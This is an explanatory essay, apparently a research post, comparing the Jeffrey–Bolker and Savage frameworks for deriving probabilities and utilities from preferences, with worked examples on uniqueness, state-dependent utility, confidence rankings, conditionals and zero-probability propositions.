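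des(Vienna or desk job) = (0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.2 = 3

des(Prague or desk job) = (0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.4 = 4

She would rather hear "Prague or the desk job" than the same news with the other city in place of Prague. An observer who knows only that she likes the two cities equally, and likes the desk job less, can infer from this that she thinks Prague is more likely, because the desk job is then less probable if the news is true.

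The preference reverses if the third city is better than both Vienna and Prague. If Rome is worth 9 and has a probability of 0.1, "Vienna or Rome" is worth 7 and "Prague or Rome" is worth 6. She now prefers "Vienna or Rome" because she considers Rome more likely given that disjunction than given "Prague or Rome". The observer can again infer that she thinks Prague is more likely than Vienna.

Impartiality requires such tests to agree about when two propositions are equally probable. If A, B and C are mutually exclusive:

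If A ~ B but not A ~ C, and (A or C) ~ (B or C), then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D that is incompatible with both A and B.

A diplomat would violate this if she were indifferent between "Vienna or the desk job" and "Prague or the desk job" but preferred "Vienna or Rome" to "Prague or Rome". Her indifference would suggest she thinks the two cities equally likely, while her preference would suggest she thinks Prague is likelier. Averaging doesn't rule out this combination.

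An observer can also use the test to find how much likelier an agent thinks one proposition is than another. Suppose a diplomat who goes to Prague will get one of three flats by lot and doesn't care which. "Prague and the first flat" then has a probability of 0.1 and a value of 5. The proposition "Prague and the first flat, or the desk job" has a value of 3, the same as "Vienna or the desk job". If the same holds for the other two flats, the observer can conclude that she thinks Prague is three times as likely as Vienna. In an atomless algebra, there are always narrower propositions to use in this way.

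### The existence theorem

Bolker proved that if an agent's preferences meet all these conditions, there are a probability measure P and a signed measure ν such that, for any propositions A and B that the agent ranks:

A ≽ B if and only if ν(A) / P(A) ≥ ν(B) / P(B).

A signed measure adds up over mutually exclusive propositions, as a probability does, but can be negative. The utility of A is U(A) = ν(A) / P(A). In the walker's case, ν is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for no rain and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for drizzle. Their sum divided by the total probability is 3.2 / 0.8 = 4, as before. The division is needed because ν depends on probability as well as utility. For the diplomat, who likes Vienna and Prague equally, ν is 0.5 for Vienna and 1.5 for Prague. Dividing by their probabilities, 0.1 and 0.3, gives a utility of 5 for both. A suitable pair of measures exists by the theorem, but usually more than one pair fits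 the agent's preferences.

The proof is difficult, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* mention that there seems to be no student-friendly introduction to it. Bolker has since explained what each axiom contributes, with the help of a function he named after Jeffrey:

jeffrey(x, A) = x × P(A) − ν(A).

This is negative if A is worth more than x, positive if A is worth less, and zero if A is worth exactly x. For mutually exclusive propositions, the amounts add up to the amount for their disjunction. To check that "no rain or drizzle" is worth 4, set x at 4. "No rain" gives 4 × 0.2 − 2 = −1.2 and "drizzle" gives 4 × 0.6 − 1.2 = 1.2, which sum to zero.

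Bolker proved that averaging, together with some continuity assumptions, guarantees a function that balances in this way and rises with x. But its graph against x need not be a straight line. Impartiality guarantees a function whose graph is a straight line for every proposition, and the slope of each line is that proposition's probability. Without impartiality, there may be no fixed weights that explain the agent's ranking, even if it satisfies averaging.

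### How much the conditions demand

Averaging constrains an agent's preferences less than von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which applies to mixtures of any two prospects at any odds. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, as Broome explains, the odds in a disjunction are fixed by the probabilities of the propositions that form it, so there are no arbitrary odds to consider. Averaging only rules out ranking a proposition above, or below, every way in which it could come true.

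The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that averaging is not directly inconsistent with the common choices in Allais's example. An agent can rank "I win nothing after turning down a certain $2,400" below "I win nothing after choosing between two gambles", because they are different propositions. In Savage's framework, distinguishing these two consequences would create many more acts for the agent to rank, some of them nonsensical.

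The desirability of "A or B" is the value the agent expects if "A or B" is true, leaving out how it feels to hear it. An interviewer who asks what someone "would rather learn" would have to make this clear, because averaging can seem false if the phrase is taken too literally. For example, a patient might prefer either of two definite diagnoses to hearing only that it is one or the other, because the suspense would be unbearable.

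A more serious problem is that averaging rules out propositions with zero probability. If the agent prefers A to B and B has zero probability, the formula makes "A or B" worth exactly as much as A, while averaging requires it to be worth less. Bolker therefore left such propositions out of the algebra. Mongin and Baccelli find this hard to accept, because events with zero probability matter in game theory and in a single agent's decisions over time. Broome thinks leaving them out may be all right for one person. But if several people rank the same propositions, it requires the substantive assumption that they all agree about which have zero probability.

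Impartiality is harder to defend as a requirement of rationality. Jeffrey admitted, "The axiom is there because we need it". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers an argument for it. Suppose someone likes p and q equally, likes r more, and is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r". She must think p and q equally probable, since otherwise she would prefer the disjunction that gave her a better chance of r. So she should remain indifferent if any other proposition replaces r.

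This argument assumes that she already weighs the parts of a disjunction by their probabilities, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. Broome makes the same complaint about his own explanation of the axiom, and points out that Savage's P4 has a similar problem. We have reason to believe that the prize won't affect which event an agent bets on because the value of a bet is a probability-weighted average, but this too comes from expected utility theory. P4 is at least easier to grasp, because people do bet and can see why the size of the prize shouldn't matter. In a set of slides titled *The Logic of Decision*, like Jeffrey's book, Bolker (1998) compares impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

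The requirement of an atomless algebra is a strong structural assumption. The usual defence, which Savage's P6 also relies on, is that another coin toss can always split a possibility in two. This makes it plausible that narrower propositions exist, but it does not show that anyone has a preference between "it rains and the coin lands heads forty times" and "it drizzles and the coin lands tails forty times". The theorem requires the agent to have a definite ranking of every such pair.

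P6 also requires infinitely many possibilities, so Savage's original theorem has no advantage over Bolker's here. But researchers who want finitely many states can use Anscombe and Aumann's variant of Savage's theorem. Mongin and Baccelli report that Bolker's theorem has remained mostly isolated by comparison. Zoltan Domotor in 1978, and Nicolas Gravel, Thierry Marchant and Arunava Sen in 2018, proved versions for finite algebras, but without a uniqueness result.

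### Why no proposition is a final outcome

Savage wanted the value of a consequence to be independent of the agent's beliefs, and one of his examples of a consequence was a refreshing swim with friends. Broome replies that a swimmer might get cramp. Suppose a swim is worth 10 without cramp and −20 with it. If the swimmer gives cramp a probability of 0.1, the swim is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If she hears that the water is cold and raises the probability to 0.3, the swim is worth 1. The −20 also depends on her beliefs, because a swimmer with cramp may or may not drown.

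In an atomless algebra, every proposition divides into narrower ones, so its desirability always depends on how likely each of those is. Broome grants that the value of a complete possible world might not depend on beliefs about probability. But no proposition in the algebra describes just one world, so the agent never has to rank individual worlds.

Bradley doubts that people have any preferences independent of their beliefs. Most of us want to be rich, attractive and healthy, but not if others would envy us enough to kill us. If he is right, Bolker's algebra is more realistic than Savage's list of consequences, but it makes the observer's work harder. Ramsey's method for comparing probabilities relied on a prize whose value stayed the same however a coin landed. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, the observer can't assume that any prize will keep its value when the agent's beliefs change.

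Suppose two people are waiting for the results of a medical test. To both, being healthy is worth 1,000 more than being ill, and winning an unlikely prize would be worth another 100. The first thinks health and illness equally likely, so learning that she is healthy would raise the value she expects by 500. The second is already 99% sure that he is healthy, so the same news would raise the value he expects by only 10. She would therefore rather learn that she is healthy than that she has won the prize, while he would rather learn that he has won the prize. An observer who ignored their beliefs would wrongly conclude that he cares more about the prize than about his health.

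## How tightly do preferences fix beliefs and values?

Under Savage's theorem, an agent's preferences determine a single probability function, and they determine the utilities except for the choice of zero point and unit. Under Bolker's theorem, more than one probability function can fit the same preferences, and these functions can differ on which of two events is more likely.

### Two accounts of one applicant

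Suppose a job applicant is waiting for a letter that will offer her a permanent post, offer her a temporary post or reject her. She tells two observers which news she would rather hear, including news that leaves some of this open. Each observer then finds probabilities and desirabilities that explain her answers:

| News | First observer: probability | First observer: desirability | Second observer: probability | Second observer: desirability |
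|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent post | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either post | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Temporary post | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Permanent post or rejection | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Any of the three | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Temporary post or rejection | 0.75 | −2/3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Rejection | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both accounts rank the seven propositions in the same order, with the same ties. In both, the desirability of a disjunction is the probability-weighted average given by Jeffrey's formula. For example, the second observer assigns "either post" a desirability of (0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0) / 0.75 = 2/3.

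Yet the observers disagree about her beliefs and values. According to the first, she considers an offer and a rejection equally likely, and the permanent post would please her twice as much as a rejection would hurt her. According to the second, she considers an offer three times as likely as a rejection, and a rejection would hurt her twice as much as the permanent post would please her. She can't settle the disagreement by telling them again which news she prefers.

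Broome states the general rule for getting from one account to another. If we give the proposition that is true whatever happens a desirability of 0, the rule is:

P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + c × des(A))

des′(A) = a × des(A) / (1 + c × des(A))

The number a must be positive and only changes the unit of desirability, but c also changes the probabilities. A positive c shifts probability from bad news to good news and adjusts the desirabilities to compensate. The second observer's account follows from the first with a = 1 and c = 0.5. An offer goes from a probability of 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and from a desirability of 1 to 1 / 1.5 = 2/3. A rejection goes from a probability of 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and from a desirability of −1 to −1 / 0.5 = −2. The product of probability and desirability stays the same for each proposition, and the observers disagree only about how to divide it. Mathematicians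 call this kind of change in desirability a fractional linear transformation.

Some beliefs are the same in every account. If two propositions are equally desirable, the rule multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The diplomat likes Prague and Vienna equally and thinks Prague three times as likely, so that ratio is the same in every account of her preferences. If a proposition has a desirability of 0, meaning that it would be neither good news nor bad, its probability doesn't change either. Both observers give the temporary post a probability of 0.25, and they would also agree about a coin toss that the applicant didn't care about.

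### Why very good and very bad news would help

The rule requires 1 + c × des(A) to be positive for every proposition, because otherwise some proposition would have zero or negative probability. With c = 0.5, every proposition must be worth more than −2 on the first observer's scale. This includes the more detailed propositions in Bolker's algebra, such as a rejection in a week when the applicant also loses her flat.

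If the worst of these were worth −10, c would have to be less than 0.1, and the probability of an offer would have to be below 0.55. If the worst were worth −100, the probability would have to be below 0.505. Good news sets a lower limit on c. If the best news were worth 100, c would have to be greater than −0.01, and the probability of an offer would have to be above 0.495. If desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, any value of c except 0 gives some proposition a negative probability. Only one probability function then fits the preferences, and the desirabilities are as tightly fixed as Savage's utilities.

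Having no limit in just one direction isn't enough, and we can infer little from it about how good or bad anything is. Suppose the applicant's desirabilities come as close as we like to −2 but never reach it. Rescaling with c = 0.5 turns −1.9 into −38 and −1.99 into −398. The same preferences therefore fit both a scale with a lower limit and one without.

Nobody has found a simple question that would show whether an agent's preferences are unbounded in both directions. An agent with such preferences ranks no proposition as best or worst, but Broome notes that the same is true of other agents. He finds Jeffrey's exact condition "intuitively opaque". Mongin and Baccelli call the requirement artificial, and object that it concerns the numbers in the representation rather than the preferences themselves.

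This solution does not work in Savage's framework, because his postulates imply that utility is bounded. If it were unbounded, the agent would have to rank gambles like the St Petersburg game, in which a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads. The prize has utility 2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, 4 if on the second, 8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework does not allow arbitrary combinations of prizes and probabilities, and extremely good or bad propositions can be very unlikely.

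The same difference explains why Savage's theorem fixes probabilities more tightly. According to Broome, Bolker and Jeffrey explain that other theories have more preferences to work with because their agents rank gambles that attach any outcome to any event. For example, a follower of Savage could let the applicant choose whether to bet £10 on an offer or on a rejection. But her choice would show which she thinks is more likely only if £10 is worth the same to her after either result.

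### A farmer bets on the weather

A farmer has no preference between winning £10 if there is a drought and winning £10 if there isn't. By Savage's theorem, he gives drought a probability of 0.5. But he may really think its probability is only 0.2 and value money four times as much in a drought, when he has little else to live on.

Let u be the utilities from Savage's theorem. To describe this second farmer, we multiply them by 0.625 in a normal year and by 2.5 in a drought. An act that yields x in a normal year and y in a drought then has an expected utility of

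0.8 × 0.625 × u(x) + 0.2 × 2.5 × u(y) = 0.5 × u(x) + 0.5 × u(y).

Every act has the same expected utility as before, so the two farmers would make the same choices from any set of acts. Suitable multipliers produce the same choices for any probability of drought strictly between 0 and 1, not just 0.2.

In *Expected Utility in 3D*, Baccelli (2021) calls the usual statement of Savage's uniqueness result correct but "significantly incomplete". Only one probability function fits a person's preferences if utilities are the same in every state, but infinitely many do if utilities can differ between states. We could even give equal probabilities to all states for everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates, and explain all the differences in their behaviour by their utilities. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued in 1990 that this undermines attempts to infer probabilities from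 bets. Baccelli traces the argument back to the economist Jacques Drèze in 1961, and names Edi Karni among others who developed it.

The farmer's preferences among acts satisfy Savage's P3 and P4, even though his utilities depend on the state. P3 requires his preferences between prizes to be the same in every state, and he prefers more money to less in any weather. P4 requires his preferences between bets not to depend on the size of the prize, and money is worth four times as much to him in a drought whether the prize is £10 or £10,000. Baccelli argues that stricter versions of the postulates would not rule out such utilities either, because the assumption of state-independent utility cannot be expressed in terms of preferences among acts.

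We can also add the same amount to every utility in one state without changing any choice. The farmer may find drought mildly annoying or dread it above all else, but none of the acts prevents a drought, so his choices won't reveal which. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, he ranks "there will be a drought" directly against other propositions, and the theorem doesn't assume that money is worth the same whatever the weather.

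If an observer using Savage's framework with ten possible states doesn't assume state-independent utility, they can choose nine of the probabilities freely, as long as all ten are positive and add up to 1. With Bolker's theorem, the observer can choose only c, however many propositions there are. So Savage's theorem fixes beliefs more tightly than Bolker's only if the observer has good reason to assume that utilities don't depend on the state.

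### What the farmer's choices do reveal

Baccelli points out that state-dependent utility interferes much less with measuring desires than with measuring beliefs. Multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number preserves the order of the consequences and the relative sizes of the gaps between them. If going from £10 to £20 is worth half as much to the farmer as going from nothing to £10, this is true in both kinds of weather. For most purposes in decision theory, we need to know nothing more about his utility for money.

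A person's choices may not reveal which states he thinks are possible. Someone without heirs, for example, may not care how much money arrives after his death. He would then choose the same investments as someone who was certain of surviving until they paid out.

Baccelli also considers agents who think that their acts affect the probabilities of the states. A manager, for example, might be able to make high profits more likely by working harder, but dislike the effort. Usually such an agent would violate Savage's postulates, but the two effects can cancel out. In Baccelli's example, an act yields 49, 25 or 1, depending on which of three states is true. One agent values these amounts at face value and gives the states probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. The act is worth

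49/5 + 75/5 + 1/5 = 25.

Another agent values each amount at its square root, and gives the states probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 if they choose this act. It is then worth

(12 × 7 + 17 × 5 + 6 × 1) / 35 = 5,

which is also the value of a certain 25, since the square root of 25 is 5. Both agents therefore find the act exactly as good as 25 for certain. If something similar holds for every other act, with different probabilities and utilities each time, their preferences are identical. In this case, an observer can't identify either the agent's beliefs or its desires. The observer also can't conclude from the fact that someone satisfies Savage's postulates that they think the states are independent of their acts.

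Drèze and Karni suggested that agents who can influence events might reveal more about their beliefs. Baccelli replied that this does not help in general, because the influence may not be detectable from the agent's choices.

Economists have tried to identify beliefs without assuming state-independent utility. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler gave axioms for state-dependent preferences within Savage's framework, found that many probability functions fit, and proposed economic grounds for selecting one. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (2000) examines two other systems. One, which Karni and Schmeidler devised with Karl Vind in 1983, relies on an auxiliary probability that the observer picks arbitrarily, so it doesn't guarantee a unique result. An earlier system by Karni and Schmeidler does guarantee one, but it can yield different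 probabilities from Anscombe and Aumann's theorem even if an agent's preferences are state-independent. Since two methods can each give a unique probability function for the same agent and still disagree, uniqueness alone doesn't show that an observer has found the agent's beliefs.

### Adding a ranking of confidence

The observers of the job applicant could ask her whether she thinks an offer or a rejection is more likely. If she says they are equally likely, c must be 0, and the first observer is right. If she says an offer is more likely, c must be positive, although the observers still don't know how large it is.

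Joyce developed this idea in his 1999 book, *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*, following a suggestion of Jeffrey's. The agent ranks propositions both by preference and by how confident it is that they are true, and the two rankings must be consistent. If the diplomat's preferences show that she thinks Prague more likely than Vienna, her confidence ranking must also place Prague above Vienna. With the confidence ranking and this condition added, Bolker's theorem yields a single probability function, and desirabilities that are fixed except for their zero point and unit.

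Mongin and Baccelli object that Joyce has departed from the main tradition of decision theory, which derives beliefs from preferences alone. Joyce accepts this, since he denies that the rules of rational belief depend on the rules of rational desire. The objection matters to anyone who wants to define beliefs in terms of choices. But the farmer example shows that Savage's theorem doesn't do this either, because it relies on an assumption about utility that choices can't support. An observer who only wants to know what someone believes may as well ask, provided the answers are reliable. Whether language models' answers are reliable has to be tested by experiment.

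A more practical worry is that Joyce requires the agent to compare its confidence in extremely specific propositions, just as Bolker's theorem requires it to compare their desirability. The comparisons must be this detailed because Joyce's conditions on the confidence ranking are strong enough to determine the probabilities without any information about preferences.

### Asking about conditionals

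Bradley (2007), in *A unified Bayesian decision theory*, relies only on preferences but has the agent also rank conditionals, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled".

Suppose the applicant considers the conditional "if I get an offer, it will be for the permanent post". Bradley's formula evaluates this much as Savage would evaluate an act. It multiplies the desirability of the permanent post by the probability of an offer, then adds the desirability of a rejection multiplied by its probability. The first observer gets

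0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5,

and the second gets

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.25.

Suppose some other news, which doesn't involve a conditional, is worth 0.5 to the applicant according to the first observer. By the earlier rule, it is worth 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4 to her according to the second. She will be indifferent between this news and the conditional if the first observer is right, but will prefer this news if the second is right. Asking her to compare the two can therefore settle a disagreement that her ranking of ordinary propositions left open.

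The conditional makes an offer better without making it less likely, much as Savage's gambles can change the prize for an event without changing the event's probability. It differs in meaning from "permanent post or rejection", which both observers value at 0. On the first observer's account, learning that disjunction would reduce the probability of an offer from 1/2 to 1/3, because it rules out a temporary post without changing the relative probabilities of a permanent post and a rejection.

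Bradley treats a Savage act as a combination of conditionals, one for each state, and argues that Savage's and Jeffrey's theories are parts of a single theory that apply to different kinds of prospects. His theorem gives each ordinary proposition a unique probability and fixes desirabilities up to a linear transformation. It doesn't assume that a consequence is worth the same in every state, because the formula uses the desirability of the state and the consequence together. If the farmer ranked "if there is a drought, I will get £10", an observer could allow for how much he needs the money in a drought.

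Mongin and Baccelli point out that this way of evaluating acts gives different results for assignments of probability and desirability that fit Bolker's theorem equally well. They see this as a problem for Bradley's later attempt, in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, to recover Savage's theory. But it is an advantage if the observer can ask the agent to rank conditionals, because the different results allow the observer to rule out one of the assignments.

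The drawback is a more complicated and controversial set of prospects. Bradley assumes that one's confidence in "if A, then B" should equal the probability of B given A. The philosopher David Lewis and others proved that this leads to contradictions if conditionals obey the same logic and laws of probability as ordinary propositions, so Bradley gives conditionals a different logic. An interviewer would also have to make sure that the applicant didn't confuse the conditional with "permanent post or rejection", and many people might find the two hard to tell apart.

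### A theorem for finitely many options

Joyce's theorem still needs Bolker's infinite algebra. In the manuscript *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence*, Elliott proves a theorem with only finitely many states and consequences. Like Joyce, Elliott uses both a preference ranking and a confidence ranking, and assumes that confidence is a real psychological quantity, but his conditions on the confidence ranking are much weaker. The agent must consider at least one event exactly as likely as not. And whenever it prefers one prize to another, it must prefer to receive the better prize if the event it is more confident about occurs, rather than if the other event does.

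Savage derives probabilities first and then utilities. Elliott follows Ramsey and does the reverse. Suppose H is an event that the agent thinks as likely as not. If the agent is indifferent between getting α if H happens and β if it doesn't, and getting γ if H happens and δ if it doesn't, then

u(α) + u(β) = u(γ) + u(δ).

The gap in utility between α and γ is therefore the same as the gap between δ and β. By comparing gaps in this way, the observer can put the consequences on a scale, then use the scale to work out how much utility in one state is as good as a given amount in another. If one unit in the first state is as good as three units in the third, the first state must be three times as probable as the third.

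Elliott's example shows how much preferences among acts can add to a confidence ranking. Suppose two people each think the first of three states is as likely as the other two together, and the second is more likely than the third. One gives the states probabilities of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6, and the other 4/8, 3/8 and 1/8. They rank all events in the same order of confidence. But the first person would give up one unit of utility in the first state for three in the third, while the second would want four. If there are five consequences, worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 125 acts, and each person's preferences among them are enough to determine that person's probabilities.

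The preferences determine only the ratios between these probabilities. Multiplying them all by ten would not change the order of the acts, and by convention they add up to 1.

An observer could list 125 acts, but could not list all the acts in Savage's own theorem. However, *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* needs other restrictive conditions to achieve this. The consequences must be equally spaced in utility, and the probability of every state must be a whole multiple of the smallest probability above zero. The agent must also rank every function from states to consequences, including constant acts. Elliott presents these conditions only as one way an expected utility maximiser could be, not as requirements of rationality or a description of ordinary people.

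Elliott's theorem also uses the same utilities in every state, so it can't represent the farmer who thinks drought unlikely but needs money more if it happens. His confidence ranking would reveal the problem, however. He would say he was more confident of a normal year than of a drought, yet he would be indifferent between betting on one and betting on the other, which violates the condition that links bets to confidence. An observer who saw only his bets would wrongly conclude that he gives drought a probability of 0.5.

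## Should an agent have to rank what it thinks impossible?

Savage's and Elliott's theorems both require the agent to rank every function from states to consequences. Herrmann and colleagues call this the rectangular field assumption. One such function yields a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. A walker who is sure that rain has no such effects must still rank this act against the reverse. The objection from austerity is that a model should include only what the agent regards as possible.

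### A coin that settles the weather

Broome gives a less dramatic example, an act under which tomorrow's weather will be fine if a coin lands heads. Bolker, whom Herrmann and colleagues quote, thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about lotteries they feel cannot occur. Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his own theory was that it uses neither gambles nor "any other causal notion".

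Suppose the organiser of a garden party values fine weather at 10, overcast weather at 6 and a storm at 0, and gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. If a fair coin could bring fine weather on heads and a storm on tails, the gamble would be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. To value it this way, she has to set aside her beliefs that coins don't affect the weather and that fine weather is four times as likely as a storm.

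The nearest proposition is "the coin lands heads and the weather is fine, or it lands tails and there is a storm". This could turn out to be true by coincidence. Its desirability is

(0.5 × 0.4 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 2 / 0.25 = 8.

The organiser still thinks fine weather is four times as likely as a storm, so the news is worth 8 to her instead of 5. Broome points out that setting up the gamble, by contrast, would mean changing causal relations in the world.

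Gaifman and Liu object that Savage's agent must take the miraculous six-egg omelette seriously enough to weigh it against everyday prospects. They grant that an ordinary person can imagine such an omelette, and they don't object to hypothetical questions in general, since decision theory could hardly do without them.

### Which prospects, not how many

Ranking only what an agent thinks possible doesn't always make the ranking shorter. In the umbrella example, three kinds of weather and four consequences can combine in 12 ways. A walker who thought all 12 possible would have to rank 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 propositions in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, compared with 64 acts in Savage's.

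But suppose the umbrella is too flimsy for a downpour. If there is no rain, the walker will be dry, with or without an umbrella. In drizzle, the walker will either carry an umbrella and stay dry or go without one and get damp. In a downpour, the walker will be soaked either way. Only five combinations are then possible, which leaves 2⁵ − 1 = 31 propositions, each of which the walker thinks might be true.

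There are still 64 acts, but only 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 of them avoid combinations that the walker has ruled out. Two of these are taking the umbrella and leaving it at home. The third is taking it if there will be drizzle and leaving it if there will be no rain, and the fourth is the reverse. The walker would need to know the weather in advance to perform the last two, which a good enough forecast would make possible. Each of the other 60 acts includes something the walker thinks cannot happen, such as getting soaked on a dry day.

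### Gambles as a measuring device

A defender of Savage can accept all this and reply that the gambles are only a measuring device. The observer needs the organiser only to say how she would compare the gamble with overcast weather, not to believe in a magic coin. People often answer far-fetched questions. The gambles also let Savage's theorem determine probabilities more precisely than Bolker's does.

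The reply is most convincing for bets with money. Anyone can promise the walker £10 if it rains, and the walker can rank the promise without suspending any beliefs. But such bets reveal the walker's probabilities only if money is worth the same to the walker in every state.

*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli 2015) discusses a Mr Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. The case comes from Aumann (1987), *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. Suppose Mr Smith thinks the two outcomes equally likely, but would value money half as much if she died as if she lived. He will be indifferent between £100 if she dies and a 50% chance of £100 if she lives. An observer who assumes that he values money equally either way will conclude that he gives her a 2/3 chance of surviving.

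Savage's solution was to make the result of the operation part of the consequence, so that "£100 and she lives" differs from "£100 and she dies". Baccelli objects that this creates more impossible acts. With two sums of money and two results, there are four consequences and 4² = 16 acts, but only four are consistent. One of the other 12 yields "£100 and she lives" even if the operation kills her. Baccelli also objects that this solution rules out state-dependent utility from the start, whereas the observer should be able to discover whether Mr Smith's utilities depend on the state.

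Karni and Schmeidler's method, which Baccelli favours, has Mr Smith rank lotteries over outcomes like "£100 and she has died", with stated chances. Set "£0 and she has died" at 0 and "£100 and she has lived" at 1,000. Suppose he finds "£100 and she has died" exactly as good as a 5% chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, and "£0 and she has lived" as good as a 90% chance. These outcomes are then worth 50 and 900. So £100 adds 50 if she dies and 100 if she lives. If p is his probability that she lives, his indifference between the two bets means that

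p × 0.5 × 100 = (1 − p) × 50,

so p = 0.5, which is correct.

None of these outcomes contradicts itself, and Mr Smith thinks any of them could happen. In this respect they resemble Jeffrey's propositions more than Savage's acts. But he has to set aside his own view of the odds when he considers a 5% chance of survival. Baccelli also points out that Mr Smith could never choose between "£100 and she has lived" and "£0 and she has died", because his wife would have to be both certain to live and certain to die. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility must use preferences that go beyond choices in this way.

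Savage's gambles identify beliefs only with a further assumption about utility, and an observer willing to go beyond choices has other options, such as Joyce's confidence ranking. This weakens the case for having agents rank impossible gambles in order to identify their beliefs.

### Is the answer evidence?

Suppose an observer asks the organiser of the garden party whether she would prefer certain overcast weather or the magic coin. If she accepts the premise, the coin is worth 5 and overcast weather is worth 6, so she should prefer overcast weather. But she may treat the question as one about news, and still think fine weather is four times as likely as a storm. The coin is then worth 8 to her, so she prefers it, and the observer will wrongly conclude that overcast weather is worth less than 5 to her. Or she may take the premise too seriously and worry about who is controlling the weather.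 The observer would then learn little from her answer about how she values the weather in the world she believes she lives in.

The observer can check her answer against a choice she thinks possible. Suppose she could hold the party in either of two towns, where one will certainly be overcast and a forecast she trusts gives the other equal chances of fine weather and a storm. If she picks the overcast town after saying she would prefer the coin, her answer about the coin was misleading. If her answers match her choices in several such tests, the observer has some reason to trust what she says about gambles that have no realistic counterpart. That trust should be weakest for acts that contradict themselves, such as one that keeps Mr Smith's wife alive after the operation has killed her, because no possible choice is much like them.

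### Propositions with zero probability

Austerity also has drawbacks. Herrmann and colleagues make the austerity requirement precise by leaving out every proposition with zero probability. Bolker's averaging condition excludes these propositions anyway, and his formula for desirability, ν(A) / P(A), would give 0/0 for them.

A reader of the forum post objected that something with zero probability can still happen. A physical constant has some exact value, but an agent may give every particular value a probability of zero. This objection is not very damaging. Bolker's algebra can include ranges of values, however narrow, and no measurement could tell a single exact value from a narrow enough range. (Another reader thought that atomlessness excludes possible events with zero probability, but it is averaging that does so.)

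The exclusion matters more in game theory and in decisions over time, as Mongin and Baccelli object. Suppose a café earns 10 if it has no competition, 4 if it shares its street with a rival, and 1 if it fights a price war. The rival stays away because it expects a price war if it opens, and the café's owner is certain that it will stay away. To judge whether the threat is believable, we need to know what the owner would prefer if the rival did open. But in an austere model she doesn't rank "the rival opens and we share the street" against "the rival opens and we fight", because she is certain that both are false.

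Mongin and Baccelli count it in Savage's favour that his events can have zero probability. This only partly solves the problem, because Savage's agent is indifferent between all acts given such an event. The owner would therefore be indifferent between sharing and fighting if the rival opened. Her ranking of constant acts, which are among the prospects that austerity removes, would still show that she prefers a profit of 4 to a profit of 1, so the observer could infer that she wouldn't want to fight.

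Decisions over time raise a problem for a strictly austere model. Suppose a former gambler is certain she won't enter a casino, because she would lose her savings if she did. The model would leave out "I enter the casino and lose my savings", which explains why she stays away. The easiest remedy is to suppose she is only almost certain. If she gives the proposition a probability of one in a million, she can rank it like any other, and this is probably closer to what most people believe. But this remedy doesn't work for an agent who really is certain.

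Another reader of the forum post suggested skipping Bolker's theorem and adopting Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of "A or B" as an axiom whenever "A or B" has positive probability. Propositions with zero probability could then stay in the algebra, because the formula multiplies their desirability by zero. But this approach starts with probabilities and desirabilities, so it doesn't help an observer who has to infer them from preferences.

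When several people rank the same propositions, they may disagree about which are possible. Broome needed a shared algebra to prove, under strong assumptions, that a society's utility can be the sum of its members' utilities. Suppose two sisters are deciding whether to buy a house by a river. One is certain it will never flood, and the other thinks there is a 5% chance. If their shared algebra includes the proposition that it will flood, the first sister violates averaging. If it doesn't, the second can't express the preference that makes her oppose the purchase.

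An observer also has to know which outcomes the agent thinks impossible, so that he can leave them out. In one of Baccelli's versions of the operation, Mr Smith would be so devastated by his wife's death that he wouldn't care about money. He would make the same bets as a husband who was certain his wife would live. To tell them apart, we can ask each whether he would prefer "£100 and she has died" to "£0 and she has died". The devastated husband would be indifferent, while the certain one may well prefer the £100. But the certain husband is then ranking outcomes he thinks impossible, which strict austerity doesn't allow. An observer who insists on strict austerity therefore can't use preferences to find out what the agent thinks impossible, and has to ask about the agent's beliefs directly.

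### "I should have entered room B"

Counterfactual reasoning often concerns things the agent now knows to be false. When a reader of the forum post remarked that austerity has a "weird relationship with counterfactuals", Herrmann and colleagues replied that this was a strength. They imagine an agent who must choose between rooms A and B, only one of which contains $100. The other is empty. The agent enters room A, finds nothing, and learns that the money was in B. It then faces a similar choice between rooms A′ and B′.

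On this reconstruction, the useful part of the thought "I should have entered room B" concerns the next choice, even though the thought seems to be about a past that didn't happen. If the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the money will be on the same side again, B′ is now worth $70 and A′ is worth $30. The agent can learn this without ranking any proposition that it knows to be false.

Herrmann and colleagues admit that this doesn't work for every counterfactual. They also accept that some versions of causal decision theory may violate a strict form of austerity, even in the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, but they still consider that framework more austere than Savage's.

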